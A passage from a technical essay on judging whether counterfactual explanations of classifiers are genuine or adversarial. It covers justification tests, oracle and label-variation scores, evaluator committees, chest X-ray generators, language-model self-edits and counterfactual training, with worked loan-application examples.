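| Recidivism, random forest | 94 | 94 | 98 |

The Iris row deserves little weight because hardly any Iris cases can have reached the required 0.25, whether the R of 0.05 is a percentage or a fraction.

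Laugel and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable, but the failure rate on the two real data sets is fairly low. In the tested cases, at least a quarter of the points with the desired decision are unjustified, so picking one of them at random would fail at least 25 per cent of the time. Growing Spheres failed only 6 per cent of the time on the recidivism data, probably because it stops at the nearest change of decision, so unjustified regions further away in the ball don't affect it. The rate for all defendants is probably lower, since the test left out those with less risk of an unjustified counterfactual.

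HCLS and LORE did as well as Growing Spheres or better on every data set. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to the longer moves these methods accept, which are more likely to get past a small isolated region. For an applicant, however, a longer move means a larger change. High model confidence doesn't rule out an isolated region either. In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (2020), Laugel notes that the HCLS results include unjustified regions where the model is very confident.

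### Errors that the test misses

The test would detect change B, the loan request trimmed by a few marks, if the model's mistaken approvals formed an isolated region. Suppose an applicant asks for 5,000 marks and the model approves similar requests only between 4,990 and 4,996 marks. If rejections surround this region and it contains no borrower who repaid, no chain can reach a suitable training case.

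If the model also approves these odd sums for applicants with higher incomes, the region may join the main region of good approvals. A path then connects change B to a real borrower who repaid, so the test accepts change B, although the applicant's chance of repaying is still 0.30. The path can pass through combinations of income, term and amount that no applicant has ever had, because only its endpoint must be a real case.

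With logistic regression, the test accepts every counterfactual. The model approves everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight line from any approved application to any approved borrower stays on that side. Laugel and colleagues mention that this model has no unjustified counterfactuals by design and do not treat this as a weakness of the test. But however wrong the model was, the test would accept even the step that Wachter's search and DeepFool's attack both take.

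The same is true of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the class of the closest training case. The predicted class stays the same along the straight line from the input to that case. If one borrower repaid by luck, this classifier approves every applicant whose closest training case is that borrower, and the test counts all these approvals as justified.

Chance can justify a region for other classifiers too. In a group where 30 per cent repay, the probability that at least one of five borrowers repaid is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If the model wrongly approves this group, any borrower who repaid is a correctly classified training case and justifies the whole region. Laugel assumes in his thesis that the training labels are correct, but this problem arises even when they are.

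Change C, the mailing address in a rich district, would also pass, because many residents there did repay. The test can also reject good advice. A model may generalise correctly to a group the bank has never served, but if the approved region around this group is isolated, the test marks the advice as unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues didn't measure how often the model was wrong about justified and unjustified counterfactuals. The thesis leaves the relation between justification and accuracy for later work. Their results show that unsupported regions exist and that existing methods sometimes generate counterfactuals in them, but not how many of these counterfactuals are adversarial.

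### Adversarial images that pass

Laugel says in the thesis that justification is not meant to detect adversarial examples. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* had already reported that, in ongoing experiments, adversarial examples seemed to satisfy its definition of justification. The thesis describes such an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A neural network classified 99 per cent of the test images correctly, and Laugel used a standard attack to create 1,000 altered images that the network misclassified.

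For each altered image, he found the nearest correctly classified training image from the class that the network had wrongly assigned to the altered image. If the network classified an altered 4 as a 9, for example, this would be a real 9. He then checked 10,000 points on the straight line between the two images. For all 1,000 altered images, the network assigned the same class to every point he checked, so the test would have accepted all of these errors.

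Other research on image classifiers makes this result less surprising. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) always found a continuous path between images sampled from the same region. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89 per cent of the straight lines between correctly classified images of ships stayed within the ship class, and paths made of several lines connected every pair.

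*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) helps explain how errors become part of these large regions. It proves that, under certain conditions, a network can only produce connected regions. In one experiment, the ideal region for a class consists of separate parts. The network has to join them, and the images along the connection look like they belong to the other class. In another experiment, a path between two different-looking images of a 5 passes through an adversarial image of a 4, and the network confidently classifies every image on the path as a 5.

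*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) examines whether the regions a classifier assigns to a single class have holes. The researchers took four images that a classifier assigns to the same class, joined them in a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stays in the class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six classifiers, though they checked the surfaces only at sampled points. They point out that small changes can flip a classifier's decision even if its regions are not fragmented. Because the loops start from real images, the method could miss an isolated region that contains none.

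The test is therefore more likely to find isolated regions in forests trained on tabular data, where Laugel and colleagues found them, than in image networks. It may be useful to lenders that use ensembles of trees, but it can only detect errors in isolated regions.

### The problem of many features

Sampling becomes much less effective as the number of features grows. The typical distance between neighbouring points falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points and d is the number of features. A hundred times as many points reduce this distance to a tenth with two features, but only to about four fifths with twenty. Since ε depends on this distance, it stays large when there are many features, and the chains take long steps that can jump over boundaries. Computing time can grow with the square of n, so a hundred times as many points may take ten thousand times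 as long.

Isolated regions also become harder to find by uniform sampling as the number of features grows. A region half as wide as the sampled area in every feature fills a quarter of that area with two features, but only about a millionth with twenty. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) shows a similar effect in a network trained on small colour photographs. Tiny deliberate changes could fool the network on most images, but random changes mostly failed even when they were ten times as large. A uniform sample can therefore miss errors that a directed search finds easily.

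Laugel checked straight lines in the digit experiment because Vulnerability Evaluation scales too poorly for 784-pixel images. He adds that its scores can differ between identical runs, and that repeating the runs takes even more computation. An applicant or outside auditor usually can't run the test because it requires the bank's training data.

### Later uses of connectedness

Researchers soon adopted connectedness as a measure of quality. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) gives a counterfactual a score of 1 if a chain connects it to a suitable training case and 0 if not. *CARE* (2021) requires a sound counterfactual to be both connected and close to the observed data. It uses a clustering algorithm that sets ε automatically.

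*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "connectedness" more loosely. It lists this as a desirable property, but its illustration calls a counterfactual unconnected because the nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. Checking the nearest neighbour is easier than checking for a path, but it can give a different answer. A counterfactual in an isolated region may pass because its nearest neighbour, just across a narrow strip, belongs to the same class, while one near the edge of a well-supported region may fail because its nearest neighbour is on the other side of the boundary.

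*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) also samples a ball around a training case, but it measures the share of the ball on the other side of the decision boundary. Its hypothesis is that counterfactuals become easier to find close to the training cases as the model fits these cases better. Unlike R, this share includes regions that training cases support, so it can also be high because the case lies near a correct boundary.

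A bank can avoid searching for a path by offering a real case as the counterfactual. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) returns the nearest training case whose label differs from the model's prediction for the input. For a rejected applicant, this is the most similar past borrower who repaid. The result is always realistic, but the formula does not require the model to classify that borrower correctly, so the model might reject the same application today. The borrower may also have repaid by luck.

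## Asking other classifiers and human readers whether the class has changed

Searching for a training case that supports a counterfactual becomes too slow when the inputs have many features, but a second classifier can quickly classify any input, even an image with thousands of pixels. If the two classifiers rarely make the same errors, they will usually disagree about a counterfactual that exploits an error in one of them.

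### The oracle score

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, turned this idea into a measure. They train a separate classifier, the oracle, and use it as a stand-in for the true class. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that both the explained model and the oracle assign to the target class:

Oracle score = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f(c) = o(c)]

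Here C is the set of counterfactuals, f(c) is the class the explained model assigns to counterfactual c, and o(c) is the class the oracle assigns to it. Suppose a lender's model approves all 100 changed applications, so their validity is 100 per cent. If an oracle trained on the same loan records approves only 75 of them, the oracle score is 75 per cent, and the lender has reason to distrust the other 25.

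The formula only counts how often the two classifiers agree. Hvilshøj and colleagues leave out counterfactuals that failed to change the model's decision, so with two classes, agreement on the rest means both classifiers chose the target class. With ten digits, an image meant to become a 9 also counts as agreement if both classifiers label it a 4.

The score also doesn't account for the oracle's decision on the original input. If the oracle would have approved 15 of the 100 rejected applicants on their original applications, then reducing every loan by a few marks will still result in about 15 approvals, although nothing about these applicants has changed. A pairwise verifier instead takes both versions of the application as input.

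### Which measures favour tiny changes

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared the oracle score with older measures on image counterfactuals generated by three methods. Wachter's search makes small changes that often look like noise. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search uses an autoencoder to steer the image towards a typical member of the target class, but its results mostly looked no more realistic than Wachter's. Hvilshøj and colleagues' own generative method makes larger and more realistic changes.

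They compared four older measures:

- The distance adds up the changes to all pixels.
- IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. It divides the error of the first in reconstructing the counterfactual by the error of the second.
- IM2 compares the reconstruction by the target-class autoencoder with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares summary statistics of all the counterfactuals with those of real images.

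The table shows results for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces, where the counterfactual had to add or remove makeup. Lower values are better for every measure except the oracle score.

| Measure | Digits, Wachter | Digits, prototype | Digits, generative | Faces, Wachter | Faces, prototype | Faces, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 16 | 43 | 99 | 147 | 344 | 684 |
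| IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID | 50 | 308 | 91 | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score | 73% | 38% | 93% | 83% | 33% | 90% |

Wachter's search scores best on distance on both data sets. In one example, the target class for an image of a 7 was 9. An altered image that still looked like a 7 was about a tenth as far from the original as one that looked like a 9.

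The generative method gets the best IM1 and IM2 scores on digits, but on faces all three methods score about the same, with Wachter's search slightly ahead. A nearly black image also got a better IM2 score than a legible 8, presumably because a black image is easier to reconstruct.

By FID, where lower is better, Wachter's search is best on digits and the generative method is best on faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues write that the prototype search also beats the generative method on digits, but their own figures show the opposite, with 308 for the prototype search and 91 for the generative method.

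The generative method has the highest oracle score on both data sets, but on faces it leads Wachter's search by only seven percentage points. Hvilshøj and colleagues regard the changes from Wachter's search as unrealistic and similar to adversarial attacks, yet the oracle also assigned the new class to 83 per cent of them. If their description is right, the oracle made most of the same errors as the original classifier.

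Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the methods isn't entirely fair. The generative method explains its own invertible network, while the other two explain a conventional image classifier, so some of the difference in scores may come from the networks rather than the methods.

A test of image scaling shows how much the result depends on the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same altered digits from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1, and trained new models for the new range. The oracle score of Wachter's search fell from 73 to 48 per cent, although the pictures were the same, while the generative method's score fell only from 93 to 92 per cent. The best method on each measure stayed the same, so the oracle score can be useful for ranking methods even when its value for tiny changes is unreliable.

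### The label variation score

Some data sets have several labels for each case. A photograph of a face, for instance, may have separate labels for makeup, lipstick and smiling. For such data, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the label variation score. They train one oracle per label and measure how much the counterfactual changes its output:

LVS_l = (1/|X|) Σ d_JS[o_l(x), o_l(x′)]

X is the set of original inputs, o_l is the oracle for label l, and d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. If a counterfactual lowers the probability of makeup from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence for that label is 0.53. If it also lowers the probability of a smile from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence for the smile label is 0.01.

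A good counterfactual has a high score for the label it is meant to change and low scores for unrelated labels. The lipstick label may reasonably change along with the makeup label, so a person still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the score on artificial data whose true class is known. They gave images of digits new, random labels and marked each label in a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner. A correct counterfactual changes this strip and leaves the digit alone. The generative method did this, scoring high for the new label and zero for the digit. The other two methods changed the label less and also altered the digit.

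This is better evidence than the faces, because nobody has to judge whether the change looks right. It also shows a weakness of the oracle score, which was still 88 per cent for Wachter's search on these data.

The label variation score measures the size of a change but not its direction. It also can't detect changes to anything without a label. To use it, a lender would need records of outcomes besides default, such as missed instalments or overdrafts, and a separate oracle for each.

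### Whether classifiers share their errors

Both scores assume that adversarial changes are highly specific to one model. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) as support, but that work supports the assumption only in part. Liu and colleagues found that images altered to produce any wrong class often mislead other models too, while images altered to produce one particular wrong class rarely make other models predict that class. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that the same alteration can mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data.

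The check is therefore less reliable when there are few classes. With a thousand classes, an oracle can misclassify an altered image without assigning it to the target class, and the check still works. A loan decision has only two classes, so an oracle that is wrong about an applicant who would default approves the loan, as the model does, and the check fails.

Classifiers share errors partly because they often learn the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that neural networks tend to rely on simple features, such as a background or a watermark, rather than the more complex ones that determine the class. Test data often contain the same misleading correlation, so the networks still appear accurate. In one of their examples, a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks that differed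 between hospitals.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured how strong such a shortcut can become. They trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on datasets that linked the condition more and more strongly to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. When they altered only the direction, the prediction changed in 11 per cent of cases after training without this bias and in 47 per cent after training with the strongest bias. An oracle trained on the same images would probably learn the same shortcut and agree with the mistaken change, although Xing and colleagues did not test this.

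*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* by Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) measures transfer directly. They steered a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, with the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and a typical task was to turn a cheetah into a leopard.

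Väth and colleagues used other classifiers trained on ImageNet as oracles. They reported the share of images that each oracle assigned to the target class because, in their view, the original oracle score also rewards agreement on other classes.

The table gives the results when only the explained classifier steered the generation. The figures are calculated from the main results and the changes that Väth and colleagues report. ConvNeXt and Swin are large modern networks, AlexNet is an older one, and the robust network was trained to resist small alterations.

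| Explained classifier | Its own result | AlexNet | UNet | ConvNeXt | Swin | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | – | 6% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| UNet | 95% | 21% | – | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt | 83% | 6% | 5% | – | 20% | 1% |
| Swin | 71% | 11% | 6% | 28% | – | 1% |

Most of the changes did not transfer, which partly supports the assumption. But ConvNeXt put 28 per cent of Swin's images in the target class, while the robust network put only 1 per cent there. The robust network classifies just 58 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but it should still have put far more than 1 per cent of the images in the target class if ConvNeXt had been right about the 28 per cent. Much of the agreement between Swin and ConvNeXt is therefore probably shared error.

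Only 71 per cent of the images flipped Swin's own decision. ConvNeXt accepted 28 per cent of the images, so it agreed with at most 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent, of the successful flips. This limit is for one pair of networks, and the rate for loan models could be quite different.

### What a shared error rate of 40 per cent means

Suppose a search returns 100 valid counterfactuals, 70 genuine and 30 adversarial. The oracle accepts 90 per cent of the genuine ones and, because it shares some of the model's errors, 40 per cent of the adversarial ones. It therefore accepts 63 genuine and 12 adversarial counterfactuals, so the oracle score is 75 per cent. The check reduces the adversarial share from 30 per cent to 16 per cent (12 of 75), but 12 of the 30 adversarial counterfactuals still pass.

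In practice, the lender sees only the 75 per cent. Let O be the oracle score, g the share of genuine counterfactuals that the oracle accepts, s the share of adversarial ones that it accepts, and a the unknown adversarial share. Then

O = g(1 − a) + s·a

and therefore

a = (g − O) / (g − s)

An oracle score of O = 0.75 is compatible with different adversarial shares, depending on how often the oracle shares the classifier's errors (s). If the oracle agrees with the classifier on 90 per cent of genuine counterfactuals (g = 0.90), the adversarial share is 17 per cent when s is 0, 30 per cent when s is 0.40, and 50 per cent when s is 0.60.

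The adversarial share is even less certain for Wachter's search on faces, which scored 83 per cent. If the generative method's 90 per cent is a fair estimate of g, the share is about 8 per cent for s = 0, 14 per cent for s = 0.40 and 70 per cent for s = 0.80. Hvilshøj and colleagues didn't measure s, so their results can't narrow this range.

For loans, s may be high even where there are few similar records. If no past borrower resembles the changed application, the model and the oracle both have to extrapolate from the same records, and similar classifiers are likely to extrapolate in similar ways. Change B, which trims the loan by a few marks, may then pass. Change C, which uses a mailing address in a rich district, will pass even if the oracle is perfect, because an oracle estimates how often people with the new features repay, not how likely this applicant is to repay.

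### Committees of evaluators

Using several oracles helps if their errors are independent. If three oracles each accept 40 per cent of the adversarial counterfactuals, all three accept only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. Requiring all three to accept also rejects more genuine counterfactuals. If each accepts 90 per cent of these, all three accept only 73 per cent. If the three have learned the same shortcut, they may all accept the same 40 per cent of adversarial counterfactuals.

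Väth and colleagues' results suggest that a committee should contain different kinds of classifier. ConvNeXt and Swin accept each other's altered images much more often than the robust network does, so the members of a committee made up only of accurate modern networks could be less independent than they look.

Väth and colleagues also tested a version of the method that uses the robust network during generation. It rotates the robust network's gradient to within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient. ConvNeXt then accepted 64 per cent of Swin's images instead of 28, and the robust network accepted 30 per cent instead of 1. The robust network is no longer an independent evaluator, because it helped to create the images. But acceptance also rose from 11 to 41 per cent for AlexNet and from 6 to 45 per cent for the UNet, neither of which was used to create Swin's images. This makes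 it more likely that the images really moved towards the target class.

When the robust network was the classifier being explained, the other four classifiers accepted between 66 and 76 per cent of its images, which supports training less brittle models.

An evaluator may approve an image that explains nothing. Väth and colleagues included a network with random weights, which never assigned an image to the target class. The oracles still accepted 14 to 23 per cent of the images generated for it, because the robust network had steered the generation. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that fails to flip the explained classifier's decision. The committee's verdict is only meaningful for the images that remain.

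### Six evaluators for chest X-rays

Hospitals might use counterfactual X-rays to check whether a diagnostic program relies on the wrong signs. Xing and colleagues developed RadCF, a generator that can add an effusion to a patient's X-ray or remove one, for this purpose. They first measured its success with classifiers they had trained themselves. Because using their own classifiers could bias the result, they then rescored every counterfactual for effusion with six public classifiers, four of which came from the same software library, TorchXRayVision.

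The evaluators' AUC ranged from 0.756 to 0.864. AUC is the probability that an evaluator gives a higher score to a random X-ray with an effusion than to a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the thresholds Xing and colleagues chose, the evaluators missed between 12 and 32 per cent of real effusions, so they would be expected to misclassify some images even from a flawless generator.

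The table shows the lowest and highest shares of counterfactuals that flipped an evaluator's diagnosis. The HVAE (hierarchical variational autoencoder) is an older type of generator, and S-SPEC is a variant of RadCF that adapts fewer components to the new data.

| Generator | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| HVAE with fine-tuning on classifiers | 63% | 77% |
| RadCF | 32% | 47% |
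| HVAE, 20 steps | 26% | 44% |
| Image-space flow | 23% | 30% |
| S-SPEC | 18% | 26% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 14% |
| HVAE, 40 steps | 1% | 2% |

Success rates on identical images vary widely with the evaluator, by 15 percentage points for RadCF and nearly 18 for the 20-step HVAE. The classifiers that Xing and colleagues trained gave RadCF a higher rate, 66 per cent.

The ranking was much more stable. Xing and colleagues report an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, where 1 means two evaluators put all the generators in the same order. They write that every evaluator produced the same ranking, but two of the six placed S-SPEC ahead of the image-space flow by less than one percentage point. They also describe RadCF as consistently at the top, which is true only if one leaves out the fine-tuned HVAE.

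The HVAE leads because its generator was trained further, using five fixed ResNet-50 classifiers to score its images. This raised its success rate by 19 to 46 percentage points, depending on the public evaluator. The gain was largest on the one public evaluator described as a ResNet-50. This would fit with errors transferring more easily between similar networks, but a single case is weak evidence.

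A higher success rate could mean that the generator had learned either to draw more convincing effusions or to exploit weaknesses common to many classifiers. The other measurements support the second explanation. For effusion, the HVAE's images were much further from real X-rays than RadCF's, with a distance score of 12.8 against 0.8. The HVAE was supposed to change only the fluid around the lungs, but it altered much else. A separate classifier still recognised the patient's original sex in 77 per cent of its images, compared with 97 per cent for RadCF, and the estimated age was off by about 15 years, compared with 6 for RadCF.

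All six evaluators therefore gave the highest score to a generator whose images look suspicious by other measures. A stable ranking shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of evaluator, but the evaluators may agree because they share a weakness. Xing and colleagues also point out that they had six evaluators only for effusion, and rescored the images for view, sex and age with one.

### Human judgement of edited text

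Human readers can settle whether an edit has changed the class of a text, while other classifiers can only estimate it. For example, whether a film review is positive depends on how readers understand it. If an edit flips a model's label from positive to negative but readers still find the review positive, the edit is adversarial.

Researchers often evaluate such edits without asking readers for a label. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods by validity (whether the edit flips the classifier), number of words changed and plausibility of the text. One of the five, HotFlip, began as an adversarial attack. It replaces the words that most influence the classifier, so it can flip the decision with few changes and leave the meaning of the text the same. Methods based on large language models wrote more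 natural text but often failed to flip the classifier. A plausibility score can catch clumsy edits but may miss fluent ones that keep the original meaning.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues come closer to a human standard in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They had ten language models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, judge the sentiment of film reviews and decide how two sentences relate logically. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own label, and then labelled the edited version.

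Larger models flipped their own labels more often, with a gain of about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. To compare the edits with human reasoning, Kalyvas and colleagues used existing annotations in which people had marked the words that justify the correct label. They calculated the share of edits that fell within the marked words:

ESMP = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of edits inside the marked passages, and FP is the number outside them. The share of edits inside the passages also rose with model size (correlation 0.78). When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the important words before editing, this share went up, but the edits flipped the models' own labels less often.

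The measure checks only whether an edit falls within the marked passages. If a model replaces "superb" with "terrific" in a marked passage, the edit counts as correct, although the review is still positive. If it adds "none of this is true of the sequel, which I am reviewing here" outside the marked passages, the edit counts as wrong, although it may reverse the meaning of the whole review. Kalyvas and colleagues did not ask people to label the edited texts, so their results don't show how many of the successful flips were adversarial.

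Measuring the share of label-flipping edits that are adversarial would require readers to label both versions of each text without seeing the model's labels. If edits flip the model's label in 200 reviews that it had originally labelled as readers did, and readers also change their label in 150 of them, the remaining 50, or a quarter, are adversarial. Reviews that the model originally mislabelled have to be counted separately, because flipping the model's label may make it match the readers' unchanged label.

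## Training a classifier so that its counterfactuals resemble real cases

Oracles and human readers judge a counterfactual after a search finds it. A lender can also retrain the classifier so that the search finds fewer errors to exploit. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) run the search during training and correct the model where the results don't resemble real cases. Their method builds on adversarial training, which researchers first tried on images.

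### Adversarial training on images

Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial examples. For each training case x with recorded class c, an attack looks for the small change δ that harms the model most. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ so that it classifies the changed case correctly:

min over θ of the average of [ max ℓ(x + δ, c) over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε ]

The loss ℓ is high when the model gives class c a low probability, and ε is the largest change the attack may make. The changed case keeps its old label, so the method assumes that no change within ε alters the true class.

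In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein created counterfactuals by altering small photographs to make a network as confident as possible in another class. With an ordinary network, the changes added only fine noise, but with adversarially trained networks they often added features of the new class, such as pointed ears for a cat or antlers for a deer.

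On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered test images from 96.2 to 90.8 per cent but raised its accuracy under attack from 0 to 70.4 per cent.

The trained network was still confident about pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes, giving the most likely class an average probability of 56 per cent. Augustin and colleagues therefore added unrelated pictures to the training data and trained the network to have low confidence on them, even under attack. This reduced the average to 32 per cent and left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, at 91.1 per cent. When they also halved the size of the training attacks on the ten classes, accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent, and the network still classified 70.5 per cent of images correctly under attacks of the original size.

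Their evidence that the counterfactuals improved is the pictures themselves. They neither asked people to label the pictures nor counted how many had changed class. They noticed that features of the new class already appeared at a distance of 1.0 from the original, and questioned whether anyone should train a network to resist larger changes, since the old label may then be wrong.

### Adversarial training on tables

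The benefit may not carry over to loan applications. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that with data other than images, robust models often learn features that don't match patterns people recognise.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, trained models on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS with ε between 0 and 0.3. As ε increased, people had to change their features more to get a better decision, and a search with limited resources found such a change less often. Above ε = 0.2, validity, the share of searches that succeeded, fell to about zero on average.

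If the small changes that no longer flip the decision were all adversarial, applicants lost nothing of value, but if some were genuine, the model now refuses people who would repay. Krishna and colleagues measured only cost and validity, which can't distinguish these cases.

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) argue that recourse should raise a person's real propensity to repay. They point out that adversarial training with a fixed ε can work against this. If the model keeps its boundary at least ε away from everyone, the nearest counterfactual requires a change of at least ε and is still at least ε from the nearest approved case. In their illustration, adversarial training moves the counterfactual farther from the person and makes it less like the approved group.

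Adaptive training gives each case its own ε, for example by increasing it when the attack fails and reducing it when the attack succeeds. On Adult and two credit data sets, this produced counterfactuals that were easier for people to achieve than those from a fixed ε. One variant, which widens the margin around correctly classified cases, produced counterfactuals about as easy to achieve as those from ordinary training.

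With the Growing Spheres search, the counterfactuals also lay closer to the desired class. But Hardy and colleagues' formula defines this class as the people the model approves, whether or not they repaid, so a model that approved the wrong people could do well on this measure.

### The training loop

Counterfactual training compares the search results with people whose recorded outcome was good. Each round has four steps:

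1. The program draws a sample of training cases. For each one it picks a target class at random, different from the class the model currently predicts, and a random real case from that class.
2. It searches for a counterfactual by gradient descent, changing the case step by step towards the target class.
3. If the model's probability for the target class reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the counterfactual is mature. The program also saves an earlier, immature version from the same search to use as an adversarial example.
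4. It mixes these results with ordinary training cases and updates the model's weights.

The next round searches the updated model, so the program keeps looking for whatever errors remain.

Step 2 can use different search methods, but ECCCo gave the best results. It looks for counterfactuals that fit what the classifier has learned about the target class. A search that used a separate generative model to keep its counterfactuals realistic worked less well. Altmeyer and colleagues explain that the classifier can't learn much from counterfactuals whose realism comes from another model.

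### The loss

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the cases:

L(θ) = ℓ(x, c) + λ_div [E(x⁺, k) − E(x_CE, k)] + λ_adv ℓ(x_AE, c_AE) + λ_reg [E(x⁺, k)² + E(x_CE, k)²]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and x is an ordinary training case with recorded class c.
- ℓ(x, c) is the ordinary classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class c.
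- k is the target class, x⁺ is a real case from that class, and x_CE is a mature counterfactual for it.
- E(x, k) is the energy, which is minus the model's raw score for class k before it converts the scores into probabilities.
- x_AE is the immature counterfactual, and c_AE is the class of the case from which the search started.
- λ_div, λ_adv and λ_reg set the weight of each extra term. By default, λ_div is 0.5 and λ_adv is 0.25, while λ_reg ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 depending on the data.

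The second term makes counterfactuals more realistic. Suppose the search for a rejected applicant ends at a point with a raw score of 2.0 for "repaid", and a real borrower who repaid has a score of 1.5. The energies are −2.0 and −1.5, so the bracket is −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5. Training reduces this difference by lowering the counterfactual's score and raising the real borrower's. The next search from the same applicant is then less likely to stop there and more likely to end near people who repaid. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two adjustments largely cancel.

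The bracket has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it by making the raw scores ever more extreme. The last term prevents this by penalising large energies.

The third term is a form of adversarial training that needs no separate attack. The program takes the last version of the counterfactual in which every feature has changed by less than ε and trains the model to give it the original class. If ε is 0.1 and the largest change to any feature is 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three, the program uses the second version. Altmeyer and colleagues define an adversarial example by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben requires a misclassification.

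The assumption behind this term is correct for change B, which trims the loan by a few marks, so training should remove the error if the search finds it. But a small change might really improve another applicant's chance of repaying, and the same term would train the model to ignore that change.

### Features that people cannot change

If a lender marks age as fixed, the search does not change it. A counterfactual for a young applicant may then look unrealistic only because most borrowers who repaid are older. To avoid penalising this, the program copies the applicant's age into the real case x⁺ before it computes the second term. For features that can only increase or only decrease, it copies the applicant's value when the real case lies in the forbidden direction.

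In a linear model, the second term adjusts each feature's weight in proportion to the difference between that feature's values in x⁺ and x_CE. After the copying, the difference in age is zero, so this term doesn't change the weight of age while it strengthens others. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes the model relatively less sensitive to the fixed feature. Their proof assumes that the model is linear, that the features are independent and normally distributed with equal spread in each class, and that at least one changeable feature helps to tell the classes apart.

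Their tests on networks mostly agree. Sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on a data set of credit card clients, but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, another lending data set.

### Results on nine data sets

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on four artificial data sets, four tables of real data and the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They compared the results with those of a small network of the same design trained in the ordinary way, which they call a weak baseline.

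They measured plausibility in two ways. The first measure is the average distance from a counterfactual to all real cases of the target class. It can be misleading, because a point in the middle of a class may be close to the real cases on average but resemble none of them. For example, if the cases form a ring of radius 1, the empty centre has an average distance of 1.27 (adding the absolute differences in both features), while every point on the ring has an average of at least 1.6. The second measure avoids this problem by comparing the counterfactuals as a group with the real cases as a group, and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

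The table shows how counterfactual training changed the results on the real data. Negative numbers mean that the counterfactuals became more plausible or required smaller changes. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant. The fixed feature was age in the tabular datasets and the outer rows of pixels in MNIST.

| Data | Average distance | Group difference | Cost, feature fixed | Cost, nothing fixed | Validity, nothing fixed |
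|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0%* | −34% | −4%* | +5%* | 99% → 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | +33% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card clients | −10% | −50% | +18% | −27% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | +22% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +70%* | +35% | +41% | 100% → 100% |

Plausibility improved on most data sets, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Even real cases have an average distance above zero, so a 10 per cent reduction could be most of what was possible or very little. Altmeyer and colleagues also report that implausibility fell by up to 90 per cent. This figure comes from the group difference on artificial data arranged in circles, where the value already rounded to 0.00 before the new training.

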